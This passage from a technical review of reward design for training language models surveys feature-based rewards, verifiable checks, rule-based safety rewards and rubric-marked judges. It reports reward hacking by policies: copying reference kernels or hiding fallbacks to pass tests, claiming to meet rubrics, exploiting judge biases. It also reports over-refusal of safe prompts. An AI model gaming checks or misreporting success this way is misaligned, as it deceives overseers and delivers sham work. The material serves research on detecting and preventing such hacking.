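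*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this to repair policies that had already learned to hack their reward. The method first reconstructs what training had rewarded by training a new reward network to distinguish the trained policy's responses from the original policy's. The network's scores correlated with the original reward at 0.89 or higher. An autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into features. Given some known examples of hacking, the method flags any feature that adds to the reward on those examples and has an average contribution there more than two standard deviations above normal. Developers can drop or penalise the flagged features and train the policy again.

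Beigi and colleagues tested verbosity, excessive refusals and a synthetic case of overoptimisation. The flagged features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision, and retraining significantly reduced hacking while keeping capabilities within 3% of the original policy's.

This is good evidence that splitting a reward into features can improve a policy, but it is less clear evidence that making those features readable helps. The method selects features by a statistic, so it would work even if nobody could interpret them. The information bottleneck also reduced overoptimisation without named features. Isolating the effect of names would require comparing named features with the same number of unnamed ones from the same network, which none of these studies did.

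Readable features have a clearer advantage when nobody has examples of reward hacking yet. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 online post, examined a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Some features raised the score for phrases such as "You're right" and "Thank you", and others lowered it for web addresses and "I don't know". Adding an irrelevant exchange of thanks to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's score. A person can recognise this as a mistake before seeing a policy exploit it.

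The explanations were incomplete, since removing the relevant features rarely closed the whole gap in score, but they pointed to a cause in the data. One reader of the post found 940 training pairs in which only the rejected response contained a web address, and 199 in which only the preferred response did. A developer who knows this can add pairs in which the response with the address is better.

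Another reader asked whether the autoencoder was necessary, since developers already find such cues by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. The post's author replied that edits often change several things at once, and that the features show which of those changes affected the score. Nobody in the exchange had measured whether using the autoencoder finds more errors than careful reading does.

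## Rules and automatic checks, alone and mixed with a learned model

A weighted sum of named features still needs a language model to rate most of the features. Some rewards need no model, because a program can compare an answer with the correct one, run code against tests, or check that a response follows a required format. Developers call these *verifiable rewards*. They have no weights to fit, so they can't pick up noise or habits from preference labels. But the program can still accept responses that nobody wanted.

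### Answer matching, unit tests and format checks

According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rule-based rewards often have two terms:

R = R(correct) + R(format)

The first term checks whether the final answer matches the known one. The second checks the layout, such as whether the final answer is in a box. Without a fixed layout, the program could mistake a number in the working for the answer. Even a reward this simple can misdirect training. If each term is worth one point, a policy that formats half its responses correctly can gain 0.5 points on average by fixing the format, without solving any more problems. The same paper reports that training on rule-based rewards for mathematics can focus too much on format.

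Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used such rewards to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on mathematics, programming and logic problems. They gave the two terms equal weight. For programming problems, the correctness check ran the code on test cases. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

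The team said they didn't use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward model in response would take a lot of computation and complicate the process.

Developers who trust a check also tend to let the policy move further from its starting point. DeepSeek gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001 and reset the reference model to the latest policy every 400 steps. Some recent projects drop the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. This speeds up learning if the check is right, but leaves little to limit the policy's drift if the check is wrong.

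### Where DeepSeek still used learned reward models

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did less well at writing and open-ended questions. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore added two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged. The team had V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. The reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

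Despite these precautions and the size of the network, training led to what Guo and colleagues describe as reward hacking. The helpfulness reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than a fall in measured helpfulness would be, because the policy may simply have lost one skill while learning another. The team responded by limiting training against the learned rewards, using preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning.

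That still had a large effect. Over the whole last stage, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and the Arena Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose by less than two points. Part of the Arena Hard gain may come from how the team built the reward model, since they collected V3's judgments with Arena Hard's own prompt format.

The team also wrote a rule to stop the model from mixing languages, which rewarded the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the rule kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance on code. A rule can therefore improve one thing people want, such as readable reasoning, while making another worse.

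### Word overlap as a reward

Most instructions have no single correct answer, but a program can still compare a response with a good example. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, did this with BLEU, an old measure of translation quality that counts matching words:

BLEU = B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the response's words that also appear in the reference text, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. B penalises short responses. It is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response.

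Suppose an 80-word response has a 100-word reference, and the four shares are 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The fourth root of their product is 0.245 and B is 0.78, so the score is 0.19. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a correct answer worded differently from the reference scores badly.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless found that BLEU predicted people's choices almost as well as large reward models. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. When BLEU scored answers against five reference answers from strong language models, it agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one). Always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. With this many prompts, each figure has a standard error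 of about 1.5 points.

They then trained policies on 5,000 prompts, using BLEU, the 8-billion-parameter reward model, or random numbers as the reward. For comparison, they trained other policies to imitate the reference answers directly. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with a language model as judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
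| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitation of references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU nearly matched the reward model on two policies and slightly outperformed it on the third. Comparison with the random reward shows that most of the gain on the Qwen models was not just a side effect of reinforcement learning. The policy trained on BLEU also made more accurate factual statements on two of three question sets and was about as accurate on the third.

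In the human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The first judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so two equally good policies would score above 50%. The second annotator's figure therefore suggests that the BLEU-trained policy was at best level with the other.

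Most of the information about quality came from the references, so BLEU's success doesn't mean that a crude reward is enough by itself. When a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote the single reference, agreement with users fell to 60.9%, below the rate for always choosing the longer answer. With the same scoring formula, a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%.

The experiment also involved little optimisation. Each policy trained once on the 5,000 prompts with eight responses to each, or 40,000 scored responses, less than 1% of the number in R1-Zero's training. The experiment therefore can't show whether BLEU would still work as a reward under heavier optimisation. BLEU does have one advantage in that case. A learned reward model may give its highest score to nonsense, but BLEU gives its highest score to the reference, so a policy approaching that maximum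 would be moving towards a reasonable answer.

Policies trained on a fixed formula also picked up odd habits. The larger Qwen policy began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!" after training on BLEU, although fewer than 1% of the references contain the phrase. After training on the reward model, the same policy often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning amplified tendencies left over from pretraining.

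### Yes-or-no propositions for safety

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that OpenAI tested for deciding when a chatbot should refuse. The method combined rules for refusals with a learned reward model that continued to judge helpfulness. It has five steps.

1. Researchers write down the desired behaviour. Some requests call for a brief refusal, others (such as requests for methods of self-harm) for a sympathetic one, and the rest for an answer.
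2. They break this policy into yes-or-no propositions, for example that the response contains a short apology or that it criticises the user.
3. A language model grades each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature between 0 and 1. A few further features combine these to estimate whether the response is ideal, flawed or unacceptable. There are 18 to 23 features in total, depending on the behaviour wanted.
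4. A language model writes four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one unsafe answer. The written rules rank them.
5. An algorithm fits one weight per feature so that the total reward reproduces this ranking.

The total reward is

R = R(helpful) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where the φs are the features and the ws are their weights. For each pair of responses, the fitting loss is

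max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives an unsafe answer 2.0 points and an ideal refusal 0.5. The rules then have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points. The weights therefore depend on the helpfulness model's scores as well as on the safety policy, so a developer who replaced that model would have to fit them again.

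Go and colleagues fitted their feature weights to preference labels. Here, written rules determine the ranking, so annotators' habits don't directly affect the weights. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

Mu and colleagues compared a model trained this way with one trained only for helpfulness and one whose reward model also learned from human safety labels. The first two columns report the judgments of researchers who were familiar with the content policy but did not know which model had written each response. The third gives an automatic grader's results on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

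| Safety training | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human labels | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The rules gave the best balance on the paper's summary score, which weights both kinds of error about equally, but the human labels produced the safer policy. Based on the first two columns, if a chatbot received equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, the human-labelled version would be better for anyone who considers an unsafe answer more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal.

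The excessive caution shows how a learned reward model can learn an accidental pattern in its data. The first policy trained on the human labels refused every safe prompt in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the labeled data, which contained too few low-ranked refusals of safe requests. They fixed the data before running the comparison in the table. Annotators' own habits also affected the labels. In one experiment, some annotators ranking responses to self-harm requests preferred those that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

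The final formula was very small, but the features it combined came from a language model grader that was one of the most expressive models available. Across four sizes of grader, accuracy on the propositions was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, and the largest was comparable in size to GPT-4. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

### Rules drawn from preference labels

Writing rules by hand takes time and expertise. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, therefore had a language model derive them from preference data. DeepSeek-R1 received 256 labelled pairs and explained step by step why the preferred response was better. It then turned each explanation into rules and merged the duplicates, which usually left only 1% to 2% of the original list. During training, a smaller language model checked whether each response satisfied each rule. The share of rules satisfied, s, entered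 the total reward as

R = R(learned) + 10s − 7.5

minus a KL penalty. The constant 7.5 makes no difference, because GRPO subtracts each group's average score. The factor of 10 does matter, because it sets how much the rules count compared with the learned reward model.

An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on both the rules and the learned reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training on the learned reward model alone gave 15.1%, or 16.8% after tuning to control length. Gains elsewhere were smaller, with the win rate rising from 75.9% to 77.2% on a dataset like the one the rules came from. Wang and Xiong also report less reward hacking over two episodes of training than with the learned reward model alone.

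The extracted rules may not account for the whole gain. The checking model was instructed to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise, which added a requirement to every rule that did not come from the data. The baselines with length control make this explanation less likely, but the experiment did not test the conciseness requirement without the extracted rules.

These checks are also much less reliable than a compiler. When Wang and Xiong had the model repeat its verdicts 100 times, the more common verdict came up about 84% of the time on average. Since the rules come from preference labels, a consistent bias among the labellers could also produce a rule that rewards that bias. A developer could at least read the list and delete the rule, whereas a bias spread across a network's weights is much harder to find and remove.

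### Correct checks and unwanted solutions

Programs that run code seem like the safest kind of reward, because they measure what the code does. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found several ways for a policy to satisfy such a program without doing the task. They trained language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, in the language CUDA. Each task supplied a working reference version in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the model had to write a faster one. A kernel's score was

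S = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)

if its output matched the reference on random inputs, and zero otherwise.

A copy of the reference kernel scores 1.3, because it is always correct and exactly as fast. A correct kernel that takes twice as long scores 0.8, and an honest attempt with one mistake scores far less than the copy.

In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy often copied the reference program. Sometimes it wrapped broken CUDA code in an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if the code failed. Other times it defined its answer as an empty extension of the reference program, so that running the answer just ran the reference code. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any code that contained certain PyTorch modules or the words "try", "except" or "pass".

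They had also found a mistake in the original test program. It ran the reference first and then let the kernel reuse the same memory for its output, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was left over from the reference. Running the kernel first fixed this.

These are different kinds of failure. The memory bug made the program accept wrong output. In the copying cases, the program was accurate, since the copy's output was correct and its speed matched the reference, but the score left out the requirement that the model write the kernel itself. A check that applies its criterion perfectly can still be unsafe to optimise if the developer doesn't want some of the responses that meet it.

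GRPO makes this worse on hard tasks. If only one of 16 kernels earns any reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it a normalised score of √15, or about 3.9, however small the reward. If half the kernels earn the same reward, each of those gets a score of 1. When a model can't yet write correct kernels, the copies may be the only ones that score, so training reinforces them strongly. Baronio and colleagues therefore also switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters, which could more often earn reward without copying.

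The stronger model found a subtler shortcut. In tasks with several operations, it rewrote only the simple ones in CUDA and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The researchers then banned all PyTorch functional operators. With these checks in place, the share of test tasks with at least one correct kernel rose during training from 56% to 82%, and the average speed of the best kernels from 0.53 to 1.10 times the reference speed.

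Each ban made the reward more complicated, but people chose the additions after reading what the policy had written. The bans are also blunt, since a legitimate program may contain the word "try" for good reason. They cover only the shortcuts that somebody noticed.

### Learned judges compared with rules

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared rules with learned rewards for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. The usual rules check the software's state after the agent finishes. They can reject a valid solution that their author did not anticipate, and they may stop working when an app or website changes.

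The researchers trained two policies, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on tasks in a web browser, presentation software and an operating system. They used either the rules or one of three language-model judges as the reward, and used the rules to measure success on held-out tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, they also tracked how much the pass rate on training tasks rose, as judged by the reward in use and by the rules. The unconfirmed gain is the first increase minus the second.

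| Reward | Held-out success, 7B | Held-out success, 8B | Rise by own reward | Rise by rules | Unconfirmed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22.9% | 30.2% | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

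CUAJudge shows the familiar pattern of reward hacking. Its own pass rate rose sharply during training, but performance measured by the rules improved little. A small unconfirmed gain did not guarantee a good policy, however. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain of the three judges, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it did about as badly on held-out tasks as the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was a strict judge, and its pass rate stayed well below that of the rules throughout training.

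On held-out tasks, policies trained with SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher than policies trained on the rules, about 2.9 times the standard error that Wan and colleagues estimate from repeated runs. The rules produced the highest success on the training tasks, so policies trained on the rules may have overfitted. The small number of tasks, only 12 to 24 training and test tasks for each kind of software, makes overfitting plausible but also limits how far the result generalises.

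The unconfirmed gain may not all be hacking, because the rules may have wrongly rejected some of the runs that SeekJudge accepted. In a separate check of about 1,000 runs, the rules and a judge based on OpenAI's Codex disagreed on 71. A person who did not know which verdict was which sided with the Codex judge on 48 of them. On a human-labelled benchmark of web agents, rule-based evaluation recognised only 56% of successful runs.

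SeekJudge combines expressive and restricted parts. A 9-billion-parameter language model examines screenshots and rates each run on seven scales, such as how much of the task is complete. A small model made of simple decision trees then combines the ratings into a score, and it is designed so that a better rating can never lower the score. For reinforcement learning, SeekJudge uses five of the seven ratings and adds a term for the quality of the individual steps.

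The judge still depended partly on the rules, because Wan and colleagues fitted the combining model on about 1,000 runs that the rules had labelled. To test how much this mattered, they trained the 7-billion-parameter policy on the presentation tasks with a version fitted on other data. Held-out success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the usual version and 30.4% for the rules. In that one setting, most of SeekJudge's advantage remained without the rules' labels from the training environment.

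## Rubrics marked by a language model

A rubric is a list of written criteria, each with a weight, that a language-model judge uses to mark a response. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI tested safety propositions by applying one list to every request of the same type, but developers usually give each prompt its own rubric. A rubric falls between a rule and a learned reward model. People can read the criteria and weights, which usually stay fixed during training. But a language model has to decide whether a response meets a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly", and that model can represent an enormous range of functions.

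Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual formula. Criteria for things a response should do have positive weights, and criteria for things it should avoid have negative ones:

R = [Σ w·g (positive criteria) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (negative criteria)] / Σ |w| (all criteria)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

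Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby's fever, and the rubric has three criteria: the response tells the parent to get medical help immediately (weight 5), explains how to keep the baby comfortable (3), and suggests aspirin (−2). A response that only tells the parent to get medical help immediately scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7, where the 2 is for not suggesting aspirin. One that only explains how to keep the baby comfortable scores (0 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.5.

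If the second response also says "see a doctor if you are worried", a lenient judge might mistakenly count that as telling the parent to get help immediately and raise the reward to 1. The rubric itself can also have gaps. A response that meets both positive criteria, avoids aspirin, and recommends an ice bath would get a reward of 1 even from a perfect judge, because no criterion mentions ice baths.

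### Early results with rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, using a reference answer for each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) than one trained on the judge's unguided ratings from 1 to 10.

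GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished policies, so gains on the benchmark could have come from exploiting the grader's errors. Such errors are less likely to explain a second result, in which a separate policy trained on science rubrics did up to 7% better (again in relative terms) on a multiple-choice science test than one trained on unguided ratings.

The reference answers explain part of the benefit. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts, unguided ratings led to a score of 23.9%, and ratings by a judge that could see a reference answer led to 31.7%. Rubrics written without reference answers did only slightly better, at 32.0%, while rubrics written with them reached 35.9%.

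*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable judges, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. But in the first experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), policies sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

### When the judge gives credit wrongly

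To separate judge errors from gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They ran this comparison separately for medicine and science, using rubrics from the public dataset RubricHub. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the policies' responses against the same criteria, so any difference between the panel's score and the training judge's had to come from the judging.

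Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and all three members reject criteria with a total weight of 8, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
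|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

When the policy was trained with the weaker judge, the panel found that it did not meet about two thirds of the medical criteria it seemed to be learning late in training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached about 32% and stayed there.

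Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response implied but never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the specific point required. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

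The panel is an imperfect standard. When Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely judges agreed with medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. Some of the stronger judge's apparent errors may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The rise under the weaker judge is more convincing because the HealthBench score fell at about the same time.

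Policies can also exploit a judge by claiming success. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies whose responses claim to be correct or to meet the rubric. When another language model regraded responses containing such claims, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Using a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs only the policy. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric describes without being shown it. In training with the weaker judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score kept rising.

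### When the rubric leaves something out

Using a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with that judge to the original model's. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

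| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things a response should contain and only 8.6% on errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is harder than listing the facts that belong in it. Training raised the share of wanted content that responses included from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of unwanted content they avoided fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became nearly three times as long. Longer responses contained more false claims, though the proportion of claims that were false was no higher.

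The reversal may look larger than it is because the judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found a stronger reversal using the same judging instructions but a different training judge. After standard rubric training on medical prompts, the policy's responses grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters and won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims, raised the win rate to 4.3%. The criteria may have had so little effect because each was a single all-or-nothing item in a long list.

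Their remedy is to measure *precision*, the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combine it with the rubric score (*recall*):

F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a response has a recall of 0.8 and half of its sentences are necessary and correct, so its precision is 0.5 and F is 0.62. Padding might raise recall to 0.9 but lower precision to 0.3. The standard rubric reward would rise, but F would fall to 0.45. A policy trained on F won 68.0% of comparisons with the original model, and its recall was only about three points lower than that of a policy trained on the standard reward.

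### The list or the formula

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the reversal on what the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that in medicine the weighted sum is also at fault, because a response can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting many easy ones. Suppose the fever rubric had ten more minor criteria, each with a weight of 1. A response that never sent the parent for help but met every other criterion would earn 15/20, or 0.75, while one that gave only that essential advice would earn 7/20, or 0.35.

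The researchers tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

They then trained 4-billion-parameter policies on the same criteria but combined the marks in different ways. A language model graded the policies against physicians' criteria not used in training.

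| Reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Criteria grouped, all in a group required | 34.9 |
| Judge gives one score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Changing how the marks were combined recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening responses recovered almost none. But every trained policy in the table still scored well below the untrained model, so the way marks were combined explains only part of the loss.

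The reversal also depends on the subject. Without a rubric, both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained policy in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. Because judges can disagree this much without a rubric, their preferences aren't a reliable gold standard either.

In these experiments, the less expressive parts of the reward were the main remaining weakness. A more capable judge reduced exploitation and, in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, more than halved the fall in overall quality. Letting the judge score the whole list of criteria together also helped, and lets it combine them in ways a weighted sum can't. This is evidence against restricting a reward as much as possible, but it doesn't support abandoning the rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on unguided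 ratings did worse than policies trained with rubrics. Policies have also learned to deceive judges that reason without a rubric.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, several judge biases operate at once and nobody knows when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They used the ordinary judge's score, without the added 0.5, as the gold reward.

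They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on medical ones. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, beginning between step 68 and step 478. It also hurt performance. On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, down from 42.8 before training, while one trained without a planted bias scored 47.4.

A policy found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps by dividing the odds of the feature in successful responses by its odds in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. The order was the same on the medical tasks, though six runs are too few to establish a general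 rule.

After that, how quickly hacking spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, the policy followed the required layout only 66% of the time, but it produced each of the other features at least 95% of the time. Layout was also the only bias whose exploitation grew slowly.

The researchers also built a language-model agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It receives prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, and searches for the step at which it became common. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of that step was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed hacking in three of the six. Since all six runs contained hacking, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

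### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a remedy that doesn't require a better judge. At each training step, the method removes a random fraction of a prompt's criteria and computes the weighted score from the rest. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing on the steps where that criterion is removed.

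Suppose two responses each lead the rest of their group by 6 points before scores are divided by the total weight. One lead comes from a single criterion of weight 6, the other from six criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both leads average 3 points. But the lead from one criterion is always 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the lead from six criteria has a standard deviation of 1.2. Broad improvements therefore give the policy a steadier signal than narrow tricks. The researchers offer this as intuition and do not claim to have shown that it causes the benefit.

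GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge on benchmarks with prompts not used in training. The table shows the gold scores of 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
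| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, dropping half the criteria left the gold score 16.4 points below its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none. These results come from one run per setting.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because any remaining copy can still reward a shortcut. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, three copies of a requirement are all dropped only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raised the gold score further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

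The gold judge also used rubrics, so the experiment mainly shows that dropout reduces the exploitation of judge errors. Dropping criteria from a rubric can't add missing ones, and the study didn't test whether judges without a rubric would prefer the resulting policies.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill the gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia still gets full marks. The paper's method, RubricArmor, looks for such responses and repairs the rubric in four steps.

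1. A language model acting as an attacker writes a response that should pass every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. A judge checks that the response gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge checks that the response now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still intact.

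This repeats for up to seven rounds, with each attack aimed at the latest rubric.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. Rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the prompt identified the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker described possible defects without writing a response that contained them, accuracy was only 71.7%. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

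They then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-corrected win rate of 24.3% with RubricArmor, compared with 22.8% with the best competing method and 18.2% with directly written rubrics. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, RubricArmor led the best competitor by only 0.3 points.

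The evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking is indirect. RubricArmor's lead survived corrections for length and style, which policies often exploit, but Yang and colleagues did not track a gold reward during training to check whether it still declined as it usually does. The method also relies on a language model to recognise defects, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric. It can repair only defects that an attacker finds and a written criterion can describe, so it may miss qualities that people recognise but can't put into words.

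## What a restricted reward leaves out

A restricted reward gives no credit for anything outside its rules, named features or criteria. If people value something it leaves out, improving a policy on the rest can make the policy worse overall.

### How an omission can do unlimited harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes that people want more of. The proxy reward depends on only some of them, though it measures those perfectly. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, such as money or attention, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

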